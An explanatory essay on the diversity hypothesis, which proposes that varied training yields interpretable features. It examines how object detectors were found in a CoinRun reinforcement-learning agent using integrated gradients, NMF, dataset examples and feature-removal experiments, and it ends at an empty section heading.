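# The diversity hypothesis: training diversity and interpretable features in reinforcement learning agents

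## The claim and the game it came from

The diversity hypothesis is a conjecture about when people can understand the inner workings of a neural network. It grew out of work on one small network that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The network received only pixels and a reward for winning, with no description of what the game contains, but different parts of it came to respond to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. These detectors appeared only when the network trained on a great many different levels, or stages of the game. A network of the same design that trained on just 100 levels played them almost perfectly, but its inner workings were much harder to understand.

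Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized from this contrast in *Understanding RL Vision*, proposing that networks usually develop interpretable features "if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough". The training distribution is the range of situations from which training draws its examples. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It is interpretable when people can consistently match it to something meaningful in the picture and its effect on the network's output makes sense. For instance, a coin detector should raise the network's estimate of its chances of success. The hypothesis applies "at a given level of abstraction", so variety in how objects are arranged should produce interpretable features for objects, but not necessarily for anything finer or coarser. Hilton and colleagues ran an experiment that supports the idea but still called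 it "highly unproven".

### The rules of CoinRun

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but much simpler. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how well a trained player copes with levels it was not trained on. The player's character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom, as well as boxes that the character can walk past or land on. A level ends when the character touches a hazard and dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin, so there are no points for speed or partial progress. A perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the difficulty.

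At each step the network receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image, centred on the character, and picks one of nine actions (three of which do nothing). A single image doesn't show motion, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades give the character's horizontal and vertical speed. This lets a network with no memory play from single frames. Hilton and colleagues used such a network so that they wouldn't have to visualize several frames at once. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) later made CoinRun the first of the 16 games in Procgen Benchmark, a broader test released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The 2020 work on the hypothesis used the original CoinRun rather than the Procgen version, which leaves out the painted squares and is considerably harder.

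The levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program builds each one at random from a number called a seed. The program draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles occur. There are 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, so the supply of levels is practically endless. In the code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues published, a single setting controls the number of training levels. This makes CoinRun convenient for studying diversity, because an experimenter can change the variety of situations while keeping the game the same. In Cobbe and colleagues' original experiments, an agent with unlimited levels met roughly 2 million of them during training. Over that many attempts, an agent confined to 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times.

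### How the network learns to play

CoinRun players are trained by reinforcement learning. An agent (here, the network that controls the character) observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the network's weights to make it more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected.

The network outputs a policy and a value function. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the game draws the next action from those probabilities. The value function estimates the reward still to come, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ, which Hilton and colleagues set at 0.999. By the rule of thumb in Stanford's *RL Basics*, rewards still matter up to about 1/(1 − γ) steps away, which here is 1,000 steps, the full length of a level. Since the coin is the only reward, the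 value function is, apart from the discount, the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. If the coin counts as 1 and the agent will reach it in T steps, the value is the average of γ^T over all possible outcomes, with failed attempts counting as zero. A coin that the agent is certain to reach is worth about 0.95 at 50 steps' distance and about 0.61 at 500.

The network first processes the image with convolutional layers, each of which has a set of filters, or small grids of weights. The layer applies each filter at every position in the image, using the same weights, and computes a single number for how well the patch there matches. The resulting map is called a channel, and its numbers, the activations, are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply their filters to the channels of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of patterns, building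 from edges to shapes and perhaps to whole objects. The CoinRun network has five convolutional layers, followed by layers that mix information from all positions and produce the value and the action probabilities. Hilton and colleagues found the object detectors in the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. A feature in their sense can be a single channel or a direction in the layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of channels. They chose the directions by attribution, which divides an output such as the value among the activations that produced it.

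A network can do well at all this by learning skills that work on any level, such as jumping when a buzzsaw is near, or by memorizing facts that are specific to its training levels and no use elsewhere. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which announced the game in 2018, describes the second outcome, overfitting, as latching onto the specifics of an environment.

The usual way to tell them apart is the generalization gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this for ordinary prediction tasks as the average error on test data minus the average error on training data. For CoinRun, the natural version is the share of training levels the agent completes minus the share of unseen levels it completes, with both sets of levels from the same generator. One type of network that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 100 levels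 completed about 99% of those and 67% of new ones, a gap of roughly 33 percentage points. An agent that plays badly everywhere also has a small gap, so it is safer to look at success on unseen levels as well.

### Why variety should make features readable

The "only if" half of the hypothesis is that interpretable features will not arise without diversity. Hilton and colleagues expect a feature to be interpretable only if it is general enough. They also expect training to produce general features only if the training situations are diverse, because otherwise the model has no incentive to develop a feature that generalizes rather than one that merely fits those situations.

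Suppose an agent trains on 100 levels, and in one of them a certain patch of background always comes into view just before a buzzsaw. A unit that responds to the patch is as good a cue for jumping as one that responds to the buzzsaw, so training favors neither. But a person who inspects the first unit will see it respond to scraps of scenery with no common theme, because only a coincidence in those 100 levels connects them. If every attempt uses a new level, the patch no longer predicts a buzzsaw, while the unit that detects buzzsaws still helps the agent earn reward.

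The "if" half is that with enough diversity, interpretable features will appear. Hilton and colleagues claim that this holds very often in practice, though not as a strict rule, because diversity is usually the bottleneck for generalization. On this view, the network already has the capacity and the training time to find general features, but lacks situations varied enough that only general features will work. Diversity is not enough if the feature doesn't matter to the task. A network that only needs to reach the coin would have no use for a detailed representation of wallpaper, however much the generator varied it.

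The argument is weakest in its step from general features to readable ones. The "only if" half requires just that readable features are general, which the buzzsaw example makes plausible. The "if" half requires the converse, that general features are mostly readable, and this does not follow. A network might play every possible CoinRun level well using a unit that responds to a buzzsaw on the right or to the edge of a chasm, because both call for the same jump. Such a unit would generalize perfectly but be awkward to name. Whether the "if" half holds is therefore an empirical question about which features networks happen to learn.

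Hilton and colleagues also mention a way the "only if" half might fail. They speculate about whether a big enough model could obtain interpretable features without diversity through double descent. In double descent, a model's performance on new data can get worse as the model grows to the size at which it just fits its training data, and then improve again as it grows further. If size alone can produce generalization, diversity may not be necessary for it.

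### What "at a given level of abstraction" means

The qualifier about level of abstraction matters because a game can be varied in one respect and monotonous in another. A level of abstraction is the level of detail at which a feature describes the game. CoinRun has at least three: patterns of pixels, objects and their positions, and the rules of play.

The generator places platforms, boxes and hazards in new positions and combinations in every level. The drawings vary much less. The character comes in a few colours and the enemies in several designs, so a network trained on millions of frames will have seen each one many times. The rules of movement and death do not vary at all. The coin, which is the goal, is also always in the same place during training, as Neel Nanda points out in *200 COP in MI*, part of a series of open problems in interpretability that began in December 2022.

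In this game, the hypothesis implies that features for objects should be interpretable and features for pixel patterns and rules should not. Hilton and colleagues report roughly this pattern, having found every layer except the third much harder to interpret. The low-level features seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour configurations, and the high-level ones seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher. This match is weak confirmation because it was one of the two observations that suggested the hypothesis (the other was the need for many training levels).

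The hypothesis also depends on terms that are not yet well defined. CoinRun is as diverse as it could be when measured against its own level generator. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that stating precisely how its rules or graphics lack diversity would require a distribution over levels from a wider class of games. They list the meanings of "level of abstraction" and "interpretable feature" among their open questions. Until someone settles these questions, a defender of the hypothesis can respond to any uninterpretable feature in a well-trained agent by saying that training was not diverse enough at the level of abstraction that mattered. A fair test has to specify in advance what varies in training and which features should become more interpretable as a result.

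### What the hypothesis predicts, and the links to test

If the hypothesis is right, agents should become easier to interpret as their environments become more varied. This is counterintuitive, because a more varied environment seems to call for a more complicated network. The hypothesis gave Hilton and colleagues some optimism that existing interpretability methods might become easier to apply as people train models on more complex tasks. An agent with clean, nameable features after training on a narrow set of situations would count against the hypothesis. So would an agent that trained on very varied situations and plays well on new ones, but remains opaque at the level of abstraction at which its training varied.

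Because the reasoning runs from diversity to interpretability by way of generalization, there are three links to examine, and they call for different evidence.

An experimenter can test the link from diversity to generalization without looking inside the network, by counting the training levels and measuring the agent's success on unseen ones. This evidence is relatively easy to get, but by itself it shows nothing about features.

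**Generalization to interpretability.** Somebody now has to judge how readable the features are, which brings in human opinion. There is also a confound: agents that train on more levels usually generalize better, so comparing them cannot show which of the two changes made the features clearer. A cleaner design would keep the levels fixed and improve generalization by other means. Such means exist. With 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues raised success on unseen levels by penalizing large weights, and also by randomly switching off units during training. If agents trained that way had more readable features than plain agents trained on the same 500 levels, generalization would look like the cause. (Covering parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles helped as well, but that arguably adds diversity of its own.)

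One way to test the hypothesis directly is to vary the number of training levels and score how interpretable the features are, as Hilton and colleagues did with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. A positive result would support their hypothesis as worded, since it does not mention generalization. It would not establish their explanation, because extra levels can change training in other ways. In many Procgen games, for example, Cobbe and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, more levels improved performance even on the training levels. They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels carry over to others in the training set. An agent trained on more levels may therefore have clearer features partly because it has learned the game better, and not only because it had less opportunity to memorize.

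## How object detectors were found in one agent

Hilton and colleagues started with a single agent that had trained on practically unlimited CoinRun levels for about 2 billion time steps and failed only about one level in 200. To find out what it had learned, they calculated how much each activation in one layer changed the network's estimate of success, grouped the influential activations into a handful of features, and looked at what in the game activated each feature. Then they edited the network's weights to check that two of these features did what their names suggested.

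### A network designed for inspection

The network is a simplified version of IMPALA, an established design for game-playing agents. Five convolutional layers, labelled 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, process the image. Three dense layers follow, in which every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. The last dense layer produces one number for the value and nine for the actions. Pooling steps after layers 1a, 2b, 3a and 4a each merge every 2 by 2 block of positions into one. Layer 2b, where the object detectors were found, comes after only the first of these steps, so it describes the screen on a grid of roughly 32 by 32 positions with 32 channels at each, or about 33,000 numbers per image.

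Hilton and colleagues changed IMPALA to make it easier to interpret, while trying not to make it noticeably worse at the game. They removed its residual connections, which let information skip layers, so all information about the screen has to pass through every layer. They used fewer convolutional layers and more dense ones, which leaves more room for non-visual processing. They also changed the pooling so that blocks no longer overlap and each output combines the squares of its inputs instead of keeping only the largest. Both pooling changes give smoother gradients, which attribution uses to measure sensitivity.

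Cutting the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to make the most difference. The object detectors were spread across several layers of the deeper network, mixed with features that were harder to interpret, but in the shallower network they were concentrated in layer 2b.

This complicates the diversity hypothesis, because the number of layers has nothing to do with the variety of the levels. Someone who had looked only at the 12-layer network might have concluded that diverse training produces an agent that is fairly hard to interpret. The hypothesis therefore needs to assume that other things are equal, including the design of the network, and a fair comparison between agents has to keep that design fixed.

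### Dividing the estimate among the activations

Splitting the network in two makes it easier to trace the value estimate back to layer 2b. The value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)), where x is the image, A computes the activations of layer 2b, and F computes the value from those activations.

The simplest method of attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, the rate at which the value changes as that activation increases slightly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used this method for an image classifier, in interfaces that served as a model for the CoinRun work. But the method measures the rate only at the activation's final size, and the rate may have been quite different as the activation grew to that size.

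Suppose F(a₁, a₂) = a₁a₂, with activations a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, so F = 6. The gradient is (3, 2), because a small increase in a₁ raises F by three times as much, and a small increase in a₂ raises it by twice as much. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 6 and 6. These add up to 12, twice the value to be divided between the activations, because the method counts their joint effect once for each activation.

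The same shortcut can also give an input too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it is responsible for the whole output. A value function may well behave like this, since it levels off when success is nearly certain.

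Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is what Hilton and colleagues applied to layer 2b. It shrinks all the activations to zero and brings them back up together in proportion, measuring the gradient along the way. If α is the fraction of their full size that the activations have reached, the attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ∇F is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In other words, each activation's share is its size times the average gradient on the way up.

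In the example, the gradient at fraction α is (3α, 2α). The average of α between 0 and 1 is one half, so the average gradient is (1.5, 1). Multiplying each component by its activation gives 3 and 3, which sum to 6.

The attributions always sum to V(x) − F(0), the total change in F as α goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, F changes with α at a rate equal to the sum of each activation times its gradient, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Each activation in layer 2b has a position and a channel, so each attribution belongs to a particular place on the screen and a particular channel.

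The choice of baseline affects what the attributions mean. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for a network that recognizes objects. In the CoinRun network, setting layer 2b to zero still gives a value estimate of about the same order as the average. The attributions therefore explain why a screen looks better or worse than that baseline, not the whole chance of success. Hilton and colleagues describe positive attribution as good news and negative attribution as bad news, so a coin should have positive attribution and a buzzsaw should have negative attribution.

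They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. On the example above, this gives 3.3 and 3.3, each 10% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum to within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the sum. The error for the CoinRun network depends on how much its gradient changes along the line. *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a later study of a different kind of reinforcement learning model, describes its own attribution as a single-step version of the same calculation.

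A harder problem is that the activations don't have to grow together. Suppose a₁ grows to 2 while a₂ stays at zero, and only then a₂ grows to 3. The product stays at zero while a₁ grows, so a₁ gets nothing and a₂ gets all 6. This split also adds up to the correct total. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates that this is true for every path from the baseline to the input.

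Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because, they say, it is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers different sets of axioms that only this method satisfies. There are therefore reasonable grounds for preferring the straight line, but the division of credit is still partly a convention. If the value rises only when a coin and a wall appear together, no fact about the network determines how much of the rise to credit to the coin.

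How much this matters depends on the layers between the chosen layer and the output. Olah and colleagues consider attribution sound between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. In their experience, it is also more consistent for high-level features near the output than for raw pixels. Layer 2b falls between these cases, with two convolutional and three dense layers after it, so it seems reasonable to trust its large attributions more than their exact values.

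### From thousands of activations to a few features

Each frame has 33,000 attributions, too many for a person to read, so Hilton and colleagues compressed them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They computed the attributions for a few thousand images, spaced well apart in the agent's play, and arranged them in a table with a column for each of the 32 channels and a row for each position in each image.

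NMF approximates such a table as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One holds a few directions, each a list of 32 weights giving each channel's contribution. The other records how strongly each direction is present in each row. Because no number is negative, the directions cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make each one correspond to a recognizable part of the picture. Olah and colleagues found that directions produced this way seemed more independent and more meaningful than those produced without the restriction, although they describe the original numbers less efficiently.

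Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues separated the positive values from the negative ones. A position with attributions of 0.02, −0.01 and 0 in three channels becomes two rows, one with the positive values (0.02, 0 and 0) and one with the magnitudes of the negative values (0, 0.01 and 0). The same direction can then count as positive in one place and negative in another.

The table doesn't record where on the screen each row comes from, so a direction has the same definition at every position. It also has the same definition in every frame, because Hilton and colleagues computed a single set of directions for their whole sample, whereas Olah and colleagues had computed a new set for each image. With a single set, a viewer can follow one feature through an entire level.

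NMF also works directly on activations, but it finds different features. With 16 directions, it found coins and buzzsaws in the activations of layer 2b, but also several kinds of wall, the ends of platforms, the corners of boxes and the edges of the screen. With only four directions, it found buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left in the attributions, along with a feature for anything moving right, whether an enemy or the agent's character. The first four directions from the activations were less informative.

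The reason is that NMF mostly fits the largest numbers in the table. Walls and platforms are on nearly every screen and produce strong activations, so most of the directions found by factorizing activations represent them. But a strong activation may have little effect on the value, in which case its gradient, and therefore its attribution, is close to zero. A table of attributions leaves mostly what matters to the network's estimate. Olah and colleagues had suggested the general approach of factorizing activations to see what a network detected and attributions to see what caused its behaviour.

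In the CoinRun results, the interface shows the features that affect the value most, which are not a representative sample of the layer. A high share of these features could be readable even if the layer also has many unreadable ones that matter less.

The directions were also nearly one-hot, meaning that almost all of a direction's weight fell on a single channel. The factorization was therefore mostly picking out the relevant channels. Coins more or less had their own channel, which makes the coin feature easier to read than one that can be recovered only by mixing many channels in the right proportions.

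Researchers still use this family of methods. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, a variant that allows some negative numbers, to the activations of large language models.

### Putting names to the features

A direction is just 32 numbers, and nothing in them mentions coins. Hilton and colleagues named the directions by looking at dataset examples, which are pieces of real screens that excite a feature strongly. They ran a few thousand frames through the network, found the frames and positions where the feature was most active, and cut out the patch of the image at each of those positions. They limited how many examples could come from the same position so that the patches would not all look alike. If the patches all contain a coin, the feature gets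 the label "coin". (The main alternative, which generates an image from scratch to excite the feature, produced nothing recognizable for this network.)

People wrote the labels by hand, and some are uncertain. One of the 16 directions from the activations is labeled "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?" Another responds to the painted velocity squares or to the left edge of the screen.

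Part of the difficulty is that CoinRun's screen layout is fixed. The character is always in the centre and the velocity squares are always in the top left corner, so a channel can serve one purpose in that corner and an unrelated purpose elsewhere without the two interfering. To reveal such cases, Hilton and colleagues made a second version of the display that shows, for each screen position, the patch that activates the feature most strongly there.

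For the coin feature, the left half of this display is nearly blank because coins never appear there, except that the top left corner contains white squares. The feature also responds strongly when the horizontal velocity square is white, which happens when the character is moving right at full speed. So even the clearest detector in the network does not detect only coins. One could still call it interpretable, since both of its meanings are easy to state, but "coin" describes only one of them.

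### Watching the agent play

The finished interface plays back a level with coloured circles over the objects that raise or lower the value, alongside a timeline of the network's outputs and actions. Hilton and colleagues used it to step through some of the agent's rare failures and could usually work out what had gone wrong.

In one failure, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it couldn't account for the hidden buzzsaw and steered too far to the right. When the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump while standing on a box, and the character stepped off the box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform the agent meant to land on dropped below the visible area, and the jump fell short. Bad luck in the random draw of actions was often involved too. Hilton and colleagues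 chose these cases by hand, so the cases illustrate how the interface works but don't measure how often it succeeds.

They also searched for errors in the network's predictions using generalized advantage estimation, which training already computes. It compares how well an action turned out with how well the network predicted things would go. An unusually high or low estimate means that something unexpected happened or that the prediction was wrong.

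The search turned up two moments when the network "hallucinated" an object. In the first, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. In the second, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the character for a buzzsaw. The character was grey-blue in that level and was crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the mistaken one accounted for most of the drop. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

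These mistakes are good evidence of what the detectors respond to, because they separate an object from its appearance. If the coin feature depended only on being near the end of the level, a patch of background would not activate it. A patch did, which suggests that the feature responds to a certain colour and curve, perhaps more readily beside a wall. In ordinary levels, responding to those cues works as well as recognizing a coin.

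### Blinding the agent to one kind of object

The evidence so far is observational. A feature that is active whenever a buzzsaw is on screen may be what the agent uses to avoid buzzsaws, or it may be a by-product that the agent largely ignores. Attribution helps distinguish these cases, but it concerns the value, which is not used to choose actions. Hilton and colleagues therefore removed the features for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left from the network's calculations, and observed how the agent failed.

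Let v be the direction of the feature, a list of 32 weights. They built the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Multiplying v by P gives v − v, which is zero. Multiplying a vector at right angles to v gives the same vector back. Any set of activations is the sum of a part along v and a part at right angles to it, so P deletes the part along v and leaves the rest alone.

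Hilton and colleagues multiplied P into the weights connecting layer 2b to the next layer, 3a. Layer 2b still detects buzzsaws after this edit, but the detector's output no longer reaches layer 3a from any position on the screen. Since the directions were nearly one-hot, the edit is almost the same as disconnecting a single channel.

They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character had hit when it failed. They also ran the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, to see how it would behave if it couldn't see them at all.

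| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent died on buzzsaws about 34 times as often as before but was no worse at avoiding enemies. Without the feature for left-moving enemies, it hit them about 29 times as often but avoided buzzsaws as well as before. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. But enemies turn around, so an agent that fails to detect one moving left may well hit it after it turns.

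This evidence is causal, because the experimenters changed one thing and the predicted consequence followed, and it is also specific. Damage to a network can make an agent worse in many ways, so a general decline would have been weak evidence about buzzsaws. Each edit serves as a control for the other, because both remove one direction from the same layer by the same procedure, but the agent loses a different skill in each case. Hilton and colleagues had picked out these features by their effect on the value, but the test measures collisions, so it shows that the policy uses the features too.

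More recent work on language models gives another reason to run such tests. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. They described what activates each feature and how intervening on it changes the model's output. Among features for which both descriptions were reliable, the two differed in meaning 70.7% of the time. The figure may not carry over to a small game-playing network, but it shows the risk of inferring what a feature does from the examples that activate it.

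The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. If 0.37% counts as full sight and 32.20%, the figure for invisible buzzsaws, counts as complete blindness, removing the feature took the agent about 39% of the way to blindness. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the edit with further directions, but couldn't get past about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

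The network has no residual connections, so all visual information reaches the later layers through layer 2b. Whatever signals still warned the edited agent were therefore in that layer, in directions other than the one the edit removed. One candidate is a direction labeled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" in the factorization of the activations. Others may be spread thinly across channels that mainly serve other purposes, which would explain why removing more of them began to damage other skills.

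### Where the method can mislead

Attribution in the CoinRun network is very concentrated. In one hand-picked frame, the ten combinations of position and feature with the largest attributions made up more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognizes an object from a small configuration of pixels and makes little use of the rest of it. To make such concentrated attribution visible, the full interface spreads each attribution over the surrounding area, so that stronger attributions appear as larger coloured patches. This shows position less precisely, so a circle around a buzzsaw doesn't mean that the network used the whole buzzsaw.

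The signs of the attributions are sometimes wrong too. In the same frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it, although the whole buzzsaw is dangerous. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens when cues appear together. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network can add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. As long as the two always appear together, training doesn't favor either arrangement. In the second case, the wall gets negative attribution even though it marks the end of the level.

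This matters for the diversity hypothesis because an interpretable feature should affect the output in a way that makes sense. A feature can respond reliably to one kind of object and fail this test only because the level generator always places that object with the same other object. More variety in which objects appear together would remove the ambiguity. That fits the hypothesis quite well, but a feature's effect can also have an unexpected sign because of how the network divides credit, even when the feature detects its object reliably.

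Unusual frames are harder to interpret than typical ones. When something makes the network produce extreme values, attribution can become erratic. In the frame with the hallucinated buzzsaw, most features had substantial positive and negative attribution at once, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. In such frames, much of the attribution often lies outside the NMF directions, and the interface shows it as a separate remainder. This may be partly because NMF gives every frame the same weight, so a few unusual ones have little influence on which directions it finds. This weakness matters because an agent's failures are often what people most want to understand.

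Dataset examples can make a feature look more specific than it is, because they show only its strongest responses. If a feature responds to platforms, and slightly more to platforms with a buzzsaw, its strongest examples will all contain buzzsaws, even if it mostly responds to plain platforms. Something similar happens with the direction labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Every one of its examples contains a buzzsaw, but during play it is often active on platforms without one. Examples from real play also can't show whether a feature responds to an object or to something that regularly appears with it. The editing test avoids some of these problems, but Hilton and colleagues applied it only to the two features.

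### One agent as evidence about diversity

The evidence that this agent has object detectors is fairly strong, at least for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, where consistent examples, sensible attributions and successful edits all support it. The coin feature is supported by examples and the hallucination, but not by an edit. These results are enough to show that an agent trained on very diverse levels can develop interpretable features for objects.

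Finding object detectors in one agent does not show that diversity produced them. The agent had only one training distribution, so there is nothing to compare it with, and its features might owe as much to the network's architecture or the long training as to the variety of levels. A single agent with diverse training also provides no evidence for the "only if" half of the hypothesis, which concerns what happens when diversity is missing. That evidence has to come from agents trained on fewer levels, such as the one that Hilton and colleagues trained on just 100 to test the hypothesis.

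The unexplained half of the agent's buzzsaw detection also affects how to state the "if" half of the hypothesis. Layer 2b contains a clean buzzsaw detector and, in the same 32 channels, other information about buzzsaws that nobody has isolated. Hilton and colleagues ask whether "non-diverse features", their name for the hard-to-read features that tend to arise when variety is lacking, survive even in agents with diverse training. The leftover buzzsaw detectors could be an example, or they could be readable features that the factorization missed. Either way, a layer can be partly interpretable, so a test of the hypothesis has to measure what proportion of its features people can read.

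Editing agents could measure interpretability less subjectively than people's ratings do. Researchers could take agents trained on different numbers of levels, remove from each the feature that most resembles a buzzsaw detector, and compare how far each agent becomes blind to buzzsaws and nothing else. The hypothesis predicts that an agent that has memorized its levels may have no such feature to remove.

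## What the other layers and the failed visualizations show

In CoinRun, the diversity hypothesis predicts interpretable features for objects but not for pixel patterns or rules of play. Hilton and colleagues inspected all five convolutional layers of their agent and also tried to generate images of what individual units respond to. The results for the layers fit the prediction, but they also have other explanations. The generated images were so poor that Hilton and colleagues suggested refining the hypothesis.

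### Why only the third layer was readable

Layer 2b, the third of the five, held the object detectors. The earlier layers seemed to hold mostly memorized colours, and the later ones seemed to hold mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues connect this to what the level generator randomizes. With only a handful of drawings to tell apart, the network can memorize their exact colours instead of developing general detectors for edges or textures. The rules are few and fixed, so a general representation of them would also be of little use.

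A rival explanation is that layer 2b may compute single objects because of the network's design, whatever else the generator varies. A unit in layer 1a can respond only to a patch of the screen 7 pixels across, out of 64. Each layer combines outputs of the one before, so the patch grows to 16 pixels in layer 2a, 24 in 2b and 42 in 3a, and in 4a it can cover the whole screen. The early patches may be too small to include an object and its surroundings, while the later ones can include several objects at once.

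The agent that trained on only 100 levels had the same layers but was much harder to interpret, so the design can't be the whole reason 2b is readable. It could still explain why the other layers aren't. Researchers could test this by varying the graphics or the rules and checking whether the early or late layers become easier to read, as the diversity hypothesis predicts. Hilton and colleagues did train an agent on more varied graphics, but they report only how this affected their generated images.

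The failures may also come from the tools, especially in the later layers. Hilton and colleagues note that a network may have abstract features for relationships between objects or for events it anticipates, and they doubt that examples of any kind are enough to understand these. A patch from a single frame can show an enemy and the edge of a platform, but not that the enemy will reach the edge before the character lands, so a feature for that event would look like an arbitrary mixture.

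Similarly, according to *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the channels of a maze-solving agent that pursues several targets in turn don't specialize in particular targets. The agent reuses patterns across targets and marks regions of interest with negative activations. The layer would seem unreadable to someone looking for one channel per target, yet adding a constant to every position in one channel is enough to redirect the agent.

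### Images made by gradient ascent

Dataset examples show real screens that excite a feature. Gradient-based feature visualization makes a new image instead. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction makes the chosen unit respond more strongly. If f(x) is the unit's activation on image x, each step, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives it, is

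x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. If the unit detects coins, one would hope to see a coin emerge from the noise. But many different images can excite the same unit, and the procedure only climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest.

The method produces recognizable patterns for units in the intermediate layers of GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet. In the CoinRun agent, it gave comparable results only for the first layer. For later layers, Hilton and colleagues got "featureless clouds of color". The success in the first layer means little, because a unit there applies one small grid of weights directly to the pixels, so the image that activates it most is essentially a picture of those weights.

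Earlier work on Atari games had run into similar trouble. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generated inputs for Atari agents and added penalties for rough textures and irrelevant pixels to make some of them clearer. Hilton and colleagues tried several remedies of their own:

- They shifted the image randomly by a few pixels between steps, which favours patterns that survive small movements. Neither larger nor smaller shifts helped. They considered rotation and rescaling less suitable, since the game always shows its screen at the same angle and size.
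- The clouds tended to contain extreme colours, such as pure red or cyan, so they penalized strong activations in the first layer. The area of extreme colour shrank, but the images were no clearer.
- They changed the objective. Some runs maximized a combination of channels found by NMF, and others tried to reproduce the activations of a real reference image in exaggerated form.
- They retrained the agent on a version of the game with procedurally generated sprites, the small drawings that represent characters and objects. They also tried adding noise, either independently at each pixel or correlated between nearby pixels.
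- They experimented briefly with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, but didn't take this very far.

None of this noticeably improved the images. Hilton and colleagues think this is because CoinRun requires little visual skill, so the agent can recognize objects by shortcuts, such as a small configuration of pixels. On real screens, the shortcut and the object nearly always appear together. But a 64 by 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and the game produces only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Gradient ascent isn't limited to that fraction, so it may find an image that triggers the shortcut without containing anything like a coin.

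If that is right, the failed images don't show that the object detectors are missing. Dataset examples revealed coin and buzzsaw features in the same layer whose visualizations looked like clouds, and the editing test confirmed the buzzsaw feature. The failure suggests that a feature can be interpretable on screens from the game but meaningless on other images, so anyone who calls a feature interpretable should specify for which inputs.

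### Two refinements to the hypothesis

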